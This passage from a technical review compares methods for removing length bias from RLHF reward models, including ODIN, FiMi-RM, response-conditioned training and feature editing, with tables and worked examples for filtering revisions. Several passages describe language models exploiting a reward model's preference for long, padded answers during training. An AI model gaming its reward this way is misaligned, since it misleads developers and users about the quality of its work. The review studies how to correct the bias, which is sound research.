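The reinforcement learning results are better. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B against each reward model with many settings and found the best score GPT-4 gave at each average answer length. From about 210 tokens upwards, the models trained with ODIN always scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary model's runs also used length penalties, capped rewards and a larger search over settings.

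In a follow-up human study, eight college students compared answers from two models with roughly equal average lengths, in three comparisons of 60 prompts each. They preferred the ODIN-trained model in all three comparisons, by a margin that grew with length. Because the models were matched on length, this is fairly convincing evidence that the gain wasn't just a change in length, though eight raters are not many.

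### Why zero correlation doesn't remove length

Pooling across prompts is only one way a score can depend on length despite a correlation of zero. Correlation measures whether the score tends to rise or fall with length, so it can be zero when the score rises and then falls. Suppose answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words score 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The Pearson and Kendall correlations are both zero, but length completely determines the score. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring answer would always choose the 300-word one.

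The effects of length and format on the quality score can also cancel. Suppose the quality head adds 0.3 points per standard deviation of length and subtracts 0.5 per standard deviation of list use, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 in the training data. The overall slope on length is then 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. If the developer uses this head to filter revisions that are all in plain paragraphs, list use no longer varies and the slope on length is 0.3. So a score that is uncorrelated with length on the training data can still be correlated with it on a pool of revisions.

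The shared features also still contain length, and training the length head encourages them to represent it. Discarding that head only stops the score from using the length direction in those features. The remaining length information does no harm while the quality head stays fixed, but the quality head could easily start using it again with further training.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address the rise-and-fall problem. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and lets it become biased. A second, very small network then learns to predict the reward model's score from the length alone. It converts the token count into 32 numbers, much as language models encode the position of a word, and passes them through a few layers that can represent a curve. Training adjusts the curve f to have as high a correlation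 as possible with the scores. The reward model then trains on

loss = ranking loss + |corr(R, f(length))|

Training switches between the two models every eight steps so that f can be refitted as the bias changes. If f could represent any curve and always fitted perfectly, a correlation of zero would mean that the average score is the same at every length, because f would fit any remaining rise or fall. In the example with scores of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, f would match the scores exactly and the loss would penalise them heavily.

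FiMi-RM found a curved bias that rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. But f depends only on length, not on the prompt, so shifts between prompts could still mask a length preference within prompts. It also equalises only the average score at each length, not the spread.

Zhao and colleagues trained their model on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and trained ODIN on the same data as a baseline. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs.

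| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer preferred | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter preferred | Gemma2-9B, longer preferred | Gemma2-9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy differs by at most a point for Qwen and a point and a half for Gemma, but the errors divide differently between long and short answers. These figures imply that ODIN picks the longer answer in about 63% of pairs with either model, while FiMi-RM picks it in 57% with Qwen and 54% with Gemma, close to the 58% in the labels. So fitting a curve removes more of the preference for length than ODIN does, at least on this dataset of fairly short answers. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether human preferences should be entirely independent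 of length, since people often want more detail and sometimes ask for it.

### Comparing prompts instead of answers

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They argue that removing the linear relation between score and length doesn't guarantee that the two are independent, and that a scorer shouldn't ignore length when the prompt asks for a certain length. A 2026 conference paper also presents this approach.

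When the prompts in OpenAssistant test pairs were replaced with the words "empty prompt", or with a prompt from a different conversation, ordinary reward models still agreed with the human labels in 56% to 65% of pairs, about as often as with the real prompts. They also preferred the same answer as before in at least 85% of pairs. The models were mostly responding to the answers alone, and the longer answer was the preferred one in about 60% of pairs. The same models did no better than chance at telling which of two answers obeyed an explicit word limit.

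To make a scorer read length as part of the request, Cai and colleagues add training pairs in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. Suppose the preferred answer has 120 words. They add a limit that it breaks, such as "60 words or less", and train the model to score the answer higher with the original prompt. For a rejected answer, they add a limit that it meets, and train the model to score it higher with the limit than without:

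loss = −log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x with a broken limit, y⁺) ) − λ log σ( R(x with a met limit, y⁻) − R(x, y⁻) )

Both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, so a general bias toward long answers raises both scores equally and can't lower the loss. To lower it, the model has to compare the answer's length with the length requested in the prompt. A program can generate these pairs from existing preference data without new human labels. Cai and colleagues train on them together with the original pairs, which roughly doubles the training data.

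For the test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair in two ways, so that the preferred answer was the shorter one in one version and the longer one in the other. A scorer that looked only at length would get exactly half of these right. The table shows half of the six base models that they tried:

| Base model | Ordinary | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
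| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The gains over the ordinary reward model were 10 to 17 points across all six. Both kinds of new pair are necessary, since accuracy fell back to between 50% and 59% with only one kind. When Cai and colleagues left out the pairs with a met limit, the model learned a different shortcut, marking down any prompt that contained a length limit even when the answer obeyed it.

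They also used the reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, and compared its answers with those it gave before this training. With the larger of two scorers, the trained model won 40.3% of comparisons when trained with the ordinary reward model, 45.0% with ODIN and 49.3% with the new method. Its answers after training with the new method were less than half as long as after training with the ordinary reward model. Even 49.3% might mean little improvement, depending on how many comparisons ended in ties.

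For filtering revisions, the interesting property is that this scorer can take a length request into account. If it works as intended, it could leave a 700-word answer to the request for a complete washing guide alone and still mark down a 700-word answer to someone who asked for 50 words. It is less clear what it would do with the question about the wine stain, which implies a short answer without saying so. (Bu, Huo and colleagues, in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), estimate from the prompt how much length should count.)

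### Editing a finished reward model

ODIN, FiMi-RM and the response-conditioned model all require training a reward model. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, edits an existing one instead. They look for a direction in the model's features that corresponds to wordiness and remove it.

To find the direction, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school maths problems and kept correct solutions. The same model then rewrote these to be wordier, which raised the average from 171 to 477 words. They fed both versions to the reward model and recorded the features h at the last token, just before the head. The direction p is the average of h over the wordy solutions minus the average over the concise ones, scaled to length 1. For each new answer, they replace h with

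h − (p · h) p

The effect is easiest to see for a reward model whose score is simply a weighted sum w · h. The new score is

w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

p · h measures the answer's wordiness as represented in the reward model, and w · p is the head's weight on wordiness. As an invented example, suppose p · h is 12 for a wordy answer and 5 for a concise one. If w · p is 0.2, the edit lowers their scores by 2.4 and 1, so the wordy answer loses 1.4 points relative to the concise one. If w · p is −0.2, the wordy answer gains 1.4 points instead. The same edit therefore works for reward models that favour wordiness and for those that penalise it, as several recent ones do.

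Like regression, the formula subtracts a coefficient times a measure of length. But regression takes its coefficient from the relation between scores and lengths in the pool, including any part that comes from longer answers being better. The edit takes its coefficient from the model's weights and finds the direction by comparing correct solutions to the same problem, which brings it closer to the direct effect of length. A wordier solution may still explain more, and p would then include some of the credit for explaining.

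After the edit, average accuracy across five models on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa, an older reward model that strongly favored longer answers. For one of the newer models, which had been penalizing wordy answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. This rise is roughly what the edit should produce in such a model, although it would count as a failure if the only test were whether the correlation went to zero. Fein and colleagues also caution that some reward models encode a bias along several directions, and removing one leaves the others in place.

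Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons and cover five features at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and how many words the answer shares with the prompt. Their method, CIRM, works in three steps:

1. Run 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each feature.
2. For each feature, pick the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations. An automatic search decides how many.
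3. When scoring new answers, fix the activation of each chosen neuron at its median over the 500 examples.

Shinoda and colleagues present this as an estimate of a controlled direct effect, here the effect of an answer's content with its surface features held fixed. However, they hold neurons constant rather than length itself, which is equivalent only if those neurons carry all the information about length and none about quality. Their search identified 1.7% of the neurons in the 2-billion-parameter GRM and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX, mostly in the early layers.

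They then used the edited models to choose preference pairs from five answers per prompt, as in their tests of the length penalty and LOWESS. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of each feature:

| Scorer | Length | Paragraphs | Exclamation marks | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 54.9% | 55.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| GRM, CIRM | 51.7% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
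| FsfairX, original | 63.2% | 57.4% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 63.4% | 57.8% | 53.0% | 68.3% |

The edit slightly reduced most of GRM's preferences, but its preference for bold type barely changed. The edit didn't help FsfairX, whose preferences in the table all became very slightly stronger.

Models trained on these pairs nevertheless did somewhat better on AlpacaEval 2. With FsfairX, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5% and Gemma's from 55.3% to 57.8%, and raw win rates rose too. The selected answers were just as long as before, so reduced length bias can't explain these gains, which may come from some other change in the scores or from chance. With GRM, Llama gained 4.4 points and Gemma 0.4. CIRM avoids the drop in raw win rate that the length penalty and LOWESS often caused, perhaps partly because it corrects so little.

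### Filtering a fixed pool

None of these studies filtered a model's own revisions. The closest tests are best-of-N selections, where the scorer also picks from existing answers. Chen and colleagues didn't run one for ODIN, but Zhao and colleagues did when they compared ODIN with FiMi-RM. Each scorer picked the best of eight answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and GPT-4 compared that answer with an unselected one from the same fine-tuned model.

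| Scorer | Qwen2.5-7B, length-controlled win rate | Qwen2.5-7B, characters | Gemma2-9B, length-controlled win rate | Gemma2-9B, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 638 | 62.9% | 756 |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 620 | 62.7% | 712 |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 512 | 63.5% | 684 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 543 | 66.7% | 534 |

ODIN shortened the selected answers by 20% with Qwen and by about 10% with Gemma. It improved the win rate by 3.1 points with Qwen and by 0.6 with Gemma, which is well within chance for 805 prompts. FiMi-RM did better with both models. Its raw win rates also rose, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so it is unlikely that FiMi-RM was just picking short answers at the expense of useful detail.

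Zhao and colleagues also report that ODIN mainly shifted selection towards medium-length answers. A score that rises and then falls with length would have this effect, as in the example where the 300-word answer always won, but a weaker preference for very long answers could produce a similar shift. They trained this version of ODIN themselves. Six of the eight researchers also worked on the response-conditioned model, so the two later tests of ODIN come from largely the same team, which had a competing method each time.

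In a larger selection experiment, Fein and colleagues used 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and measured the correlation between score and length within each prompt. They found the wordiness direction from a separate set of 293 similar prompts, since the direction from maths problems may not suit open questions. Averaged over five reward models, the edit reduced the size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, the best of 64 answers would then differ from the average candidate by about 0.09 standard deviations of length instead of 0.23. The length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models, and the edit did better than Huang and colleagues' LOWESS correction on both measures. On maths problems, the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected answers that were correct rose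 from 62.1% to 62.8%. We should expect a small gain here, because these reward models had little length bias to begin with.

A two-headed model has less of an advantage over regression when filtering a fixed pool than it has in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues preferred building the correction into the model to using a penalty, partly because the relation between score and length keeps shifting as the language model learns, so a penalty that fits at the start may not fit later. A pool of finished revisions doesn't change, so the developer can fit a correction to the same answers that the filter will rank and check the result before training on any of them. If the pipeline repeats, with the fine-tuned model writing the next set of revisions, the relation can shift between rounds and the developer has to repeat the check.

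Filtering also amplifies any remaining bias less than reinforcement learning does. During reinforcement learning, the language model can learn to write new kinds of answers that exploit the scorer, including answers much longer than any it wrote before. A filter can only choose among existing revisions. With 64 candidates per prompt, it can still select those that exploit a flaw in the scorer, but it can't select an answer longer than the longest candidate.

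Score shifts between prompts can do more damage in a filter. ReMax, one of the two reinforcement learning methods that Chen and colleagues used, subtracts the score of the model's own most likely answer to the same prompt, so any amount the scorer adds to every answer to that prompt cancels out. Best-of-N selection isn't affected either, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. But a filter may apply one cut-off to the whole pool. If its quality head has reached zero correlation with length by scoring every answer to a guide request lower, the filter will remove many of the guides and still prefer the longest answer to each remaining prompt. As with regression, the remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score before applying the cut-off.

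## How much real quality signal do the corrections discard?

Length bands, regression and separate quality heads are usually meant to produce a score with no association with length. If better revisions tend to be longer, removing that association also discards some of the quality signal. This loss can rarely be measured directly in real datasets, because nobody knows the true quality of each revision. It can be calculated in the constructed example, where true quality is known.

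### The loss in the constructed example

The scorer in the example computes q + 0.5L + noise. If a correction subtracts c points per standard deviation of length, the corrected score still gives length a weight of a = 0.5 − c. Let r be the correlation between quality and length, which is 0.3 in the example. Keeping the top 10% by corrected score then gives

rise in mean quality = 1.755 × (1 + ar) / √(1 + a² + 2ar + 0.45)

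rise in mean length = 1.755 × (r + a) / √(1 + a² + 2ar + 0.45)

The square root is the standard deviation of the corrected score, so the part after 1.755 is the correlation of quality, or length, with that score. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a revision one standard deviation above average in quality passes the filter when its length is one standard deviation below average, average, or one standard deviation above average.

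| Subtracted per standard deviation of length | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Short | Average | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.43 | 0.99 | 2.5% | 11% | 32% |
| 0.5 (the true bias) | 1.46 | 0.44 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.8 (all association with length) | 1.37 | 0 | 39% | 23% | 12% |

Removing all association with length lowers quality by 0.06 standard deviations, or 4% of the gain, compared with no correction. A developer who mainly wants shorter answers might accept that small loss, but full removal also reverses the bias. Among these equally good revisions, the short one is more than three times as likely to pass as the long one.

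If quality and length have no real link, r is 0 and the fitted slope is just the bias. Full removal then raises the quality gain from 1.35 to 1.46. With the other parameters fixed, no correction and full removal break even when

(1 + 0.5r) / √(1.7 + r) = (1 − r²) / √(1.45 − r²)

Full removal is slightly ahead at r = 0.22, by 1.411 to 1.406, and slightly behind at r = 0.23, by 1.406 to 1.409. At this correlation, length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in quality, so even a weak link can make full removal the worse choice. A stronger bias makes full removal easier to justify. If the scorer added a full point per standard deviation of length instead of half a point, the break-even correlation would be about 0.35.

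These figures assume normal distributions, linear relationships, noise that is unrelated to length, and a single pool with no differences between prompts. They also assume that q already accounts for the burden that extra words place on the reader. They describe the average quality of the kept set, not of the model trained on it. A difference of 0.06 standard deviations in quality might make no visible difference after training, while a difference of one standard deviation in length probably would.

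### Wordy correct answers against wrong ones

A reward model has clearly overcorrected if it prefers a wrong answer to a right one because the right one is long. *One Bias After Another* tests for this on GSM8K maths problems, using a concise correct solution, a wordy correct solution and an incorrect solution about as long as the concise one. The correct solutions are like those the paper used to derive its wordiness direction. A reward model without length bias should prefer the concise and wordy correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

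The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model did so. The last column shows the result for wordy solutions after removing the wordiness direction from the model's features.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
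| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, is biased toward long answers. The other four lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution is wordy, which leaves AllenAI-Llama-8B not far above chance. Their developers trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the curation went too far. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without the curation. The rewrites could also have introduced mistakes. A very wordy solution to a school maths problem may well deserve a lower score than a concise one, but without such a mistake it shouldn't score below a wrong answer.

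DeBERTa's results also show why a fall in accuracy need not mean a loss of real signal. Its accuracy on wordy solutions dropped by 37 points after the edit, but it had been at chance on the concise ones, so it was apparently just picking the longer text.

A developer could easily miss the overcorrection in the newer models, because their scores still correlate positively with length, from 0.27 to 0.47, across all the answers in RewardBench 2. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a correlation of 0.37, even though it penalised wordy maths solutions the most. A developer who relied on that correlation would subtract points for length, and the model would then reject even more of the wordy correct solutions.

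The same work measured the loss in correct answers when a reward model selects from a fixed pool, which is closer to filtering revisions. Each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to 807 maths problems, with and without the LOWESS correction. The correction lowered the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 61.2%. Most of the fall came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four changed by 0.6 points or less. The correction made the reward models favour longer solutions here, so the fitted curve must have fallen with length. Harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, in which case a correction based on the pooled fit would treat the effect of difficulty as a bias against length. The average loss is small, but most of these reward models had little length bias to remove.

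### Putting some length reward back

A correction can also go wrong by treating all prompts alike. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the prompt decide how much length should count. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head, like ODIN, and a third head that reads the prompt and produces a weight. The final score is

score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

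ODIN discards its length head, but this method keeps it and adjusts its weight for each prompt. The weight should be small for "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and larger for a request for a complete washing guide.

They trained the model on WebGPT's comparisons and tested it against an ordinary reward model, against ODIN, and against a reward model trained on balanced pairs. In balanced pairs, the preferred answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. The table shows how often each model disagreed with the human label.

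| Reward model | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors on other pairs | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.2% | 19.5% | 0.51 |
| Balanced pairs | 37.2% | 44.3% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 39.1% | 45.1% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 46.6% | 30.5% | −0.02 |

Bu and colleagues call the first group "length-neutral" and the second "length-sensitive", but they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by what the prompt asked for. A simple question whose padded answer happened to win would be mislabeled as length-sensitive.

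The balanced model and ODIN overcorrect relative to the human labels. Together with the overall accuracies, the figures imply that human labelers preferred the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. The ordinary reward model picks it in about 74%, the balanced model and ODIN in about 48%, and the adaptive model in about 60%. But human labels can have a length bias of their own, so the adaptive model's close match to them doesn't mean it measures quality correctly.

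The accuracies on other datasets and base models are less favourable to the adaptive method:

| Test | Ordinary | Balanced pairs | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| RM-Static (helpful and harmless dialogues) | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B as base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
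| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

Balanced pairs and ODIN are less accurate than the ordinary reward model in all five tests, by up to 6.5 points. The adaptive method beats both in every test, but it beats the ordinary reward model in only two. It therefore seems to recover most of the accuracy that the other corrections lose, but is not clearly better than no correction. In the ODIN paper's tests, the loss was only about one point, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the data.

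Bu and colleagues also trained language models against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the model trained against the ordinary reward model. The model from balanced pairs won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the adaptive method's won 37% and lost 28%. The balanced model's answers were less than half as long as the ordinary model's, so some of its losses may come from GPT-4o's bias toward long answers. The test also appears to have used only 50 prompts in each of its two groups, because every percentage reported for each group is a multiple of two. If so, the adaptive method's lead could be due to chance, but the balanced model's deficit probably isn't.

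### Length as a useful signal in data selection

These tests all correct the scores of individual answers, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* gives evidence about a score used to select training data, though it selects preference pairs rather than revisions. A DPO-trained model implicitly assigns each answer a reward, which is the sum of contributions from its tokens. The method keeps the pairs in which the preferred answer has the smallest reward advantage, on the theory that a model learns most from hard cases. Because longer answers can have larger sums, a natural correction is to divide each answer's reward by its length before comparing.

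Dividing each reward by the answer's length can change which pairs look hard. Suppose the preferred answer has a reward of 6 over 300 tokens and the rejected answer has a reward of 5 over 100 tokens. The unnormalised gap is 1 in favour of the preferred answer. The rewards per token are 0.02 and 0.05, so the normalised gap favours the rejected answer.

Each version selected 10% of a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, which then trained a small reward model. The results on RewardBench were:

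| Training pairs | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Smallest gaps | 75.9% |
| Smallest gaps, normalised by length | 74.2% |
| Longest pairs | 73.0% |
| Random | 71.9% |
| Full dataset | 78.1% |

Normalising by length lowered the overall score by 1.7 points, and scores fell in all four of the benchmark's categories. This is weak evidence of lost signal, because using a different model to compute the gaps also lowered the score by about one point. The longest pairs did better than random ones but clearly worse than those with the smallest gaps. If these differences are real, length alone accounts for just over a quarter of the method's advantage over random selection. The pairs the method selected were also about 7% longer than average.

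In this dataset the rejected answers are longer on average than the preferred ones, so selecting long pairs doesn't train the reward model to score long answers higher. The result fits better with the idea that long texts contain more to learn from, in which case dividing by length would discard some of that signal.

### Good revisions in full strata

Quotas can also discard good revisions. Once a stratum is full, the filter rejects the next revision in it, however good, and may accept a much weaker one in another stratum to fill that quota. Among the twelve revisions, the quotas based on draft lengths kept D, which scored 5.2, and rejected K, which scored 7.9.

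In the constructed example, where we know the quality, very narrow length bands with equal proportions have the same effect as subtracting 0.8 from the score per standard deviation of length, so the overall quality gain is again 1.37. A revision at the cut-off whose length is l standard deviations from average has an expected quality of 1.00 + 0.3l. At the cut-off, the filter therefore accepts short revisions (1.4 standard deviations below average, the mean of the shortest fifth) with an expected quality of 0.58, while rejecting long ones (1.4 standard deviations above average) with an expected quality of 1.42. If quality and length were unrelated, revisions at the cut-off would be equally good in every band, and the quotas would not sacrifice any quality.

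Small strata add a loss that is unrelated to length. Suppose a pool of 1,200 revisions is divided into 120 strata of ten, and the filter keeps the best revision in each. The kept revisions then score 1.54 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.755 for the best 120 in the whole pool. This 12% loss occurs even if the strata don't differ in quality, because by chance some contain two or three excellent revisions and others contain none. With 12 strata of 100, keeping the best ten from each gives about 1.73, which removes almost all of the loss.

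No study of revision filtering seems to have measured either loss. The closest evidence comes from Bu and colleagues' balanced pairs, since balancing by length usually drops some pairs in which the longer answer won. But ODIN, which keeps every pair, lost about as much accuracy on average, so the dropped pairs probably weren't the main reason accuracy fell.

A similar loss can occur in reinforcement learning, which often compares each answer with the average of a group. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes a length reward that began to penalize correct solutions for being long once more than two thirds of the solutions to a problem were correct. In such a strong group, a correct but long solution can score below the average and be treated as bad. Vollmer fixed this with a one-line limit on the length reward. Filters that rank revisions within strong strata, or subtract each prompt's average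 score, can reject good revisions for the same reason.

### Correcting only part of the way

A developer who doesn't know how much of the fitted slope is bias could subtract only half of it. In the three cases with identical scatter plots of score against length, the fitted slope is 0.8, so a half correction subtracts 0.4. The table gives the rise in mean quality when the filter keeps the top 10%.

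| Case | No correction | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (bias of 0.5) | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.37 |
| No bias | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Nothing but bias | 1.24 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

Full correction gains 0.26 when the whole slope is bias and loses 0.70 when none of it is. Half correction gains 0.18 and loses 0.27 in the same cases, so it keeps about two thirds of the gain with well under half of the loss. With half correction, mean length rises by 0.57 standard deviations in all three cases, compared with 0.99 without correction. Half correction seems a reasonable default for a developer with no other evidence, although there is no particular reason to choose exactly half.

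In the original example, half correction does slightly better than subtracting the true bias of 0.5, and the best amount for average quality is about 0.35. Because the score is noisy, length carries a little information about quality that the score misses, so leaving some credit for length helps. The advantage is only about 0.01 standard deviations, though, and the filter would again favour the longer of two equally good revisions, so a developer who wants to stop rewarding padding should subtract the full bias.

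The published evidence on partial correction concerns confidence rather than length. Fein and colleagues removed, at different strengths, directions that represent whether an answer expresses low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence a reward model preferred and whether it picked the correct answer. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this correlation was 0.27 before the edit, 0.33 at half strength and 0.10 at full strength. For Skywork-Llama-8B, half strength made almost no difference and full strength cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. But the two Skywork-Qwen models did best at full strength. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero in all five models. The right strength evidently varies between reward models, so a developer has to test it on each one.

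The test data also matters. When Huang and colleagues varied the strength of their correction, going beyond full correction gave better scores on RewardBench. Human ratings of a sample from the actual pool would be a better guide.

### Minimum scores and targets for each prompt

Quotas waste fewer places if the filter sets a minimum standard for revisions and, like combination++, gives any unfilled places to the best revisions elsewhere. The quotas are then less exact, and the kept set will drift towards the lengths at which good revisions are common. Some drift is desirable if those revisions really are better.

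The standard must not favour length. In the constructed example, a developer who knew the bias was 0.5 could apply a minimum to score − 0.5L, but could also rank all the revisions by that corrected score and wouldn't need quotas. A minimum is more useful when it comes from another source, such as a set of tests for code.

An experiment in reinforcement learning supports putting correctness before length. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding short answers only when they were correct with rewarding all short answers. Limiting the reward to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter answers. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, a short wrong answer could score about as well as a long correct one. A filter can avoid this by removing incorrect revisions first and controlling length only among the rest. Lamparth and colleagues saw accuracy on open factual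 questions fall when they trained with a length penalty that applied regardless of correctness.

Minimum scores don't help with a prompt that needs a long answer, because its good revisions may all fall in the same full stratum. Targets that depend on the prompt address this. The simplest version measures each revision's length relative to the length its prompt needs, so 700 words counts as long for the wine question and normal for the washing guide. Developers could estimate the needed length from the lengths of answers that careful raters preferred for similar prompts. Bu and colleagues' third head learns it from preference labels.

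To check what that head had learned, they used questions from four advice forums, covering academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed. The ordinary reward model depended strongly on length in every forum, and ODIN depended on it much less. The adaptive model's dependence varied between forums and matched the link between length and human ratings more closely than the other two models' did.

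Four forums are a small sample, and a link between length and ratings can be biased. If people reward padding in legal advice more than in recipes, the third head will learn to do the same. The raters who set the targets therefore need to judge whether the extra words help, ideally by comparing versions of an answer with and without them.
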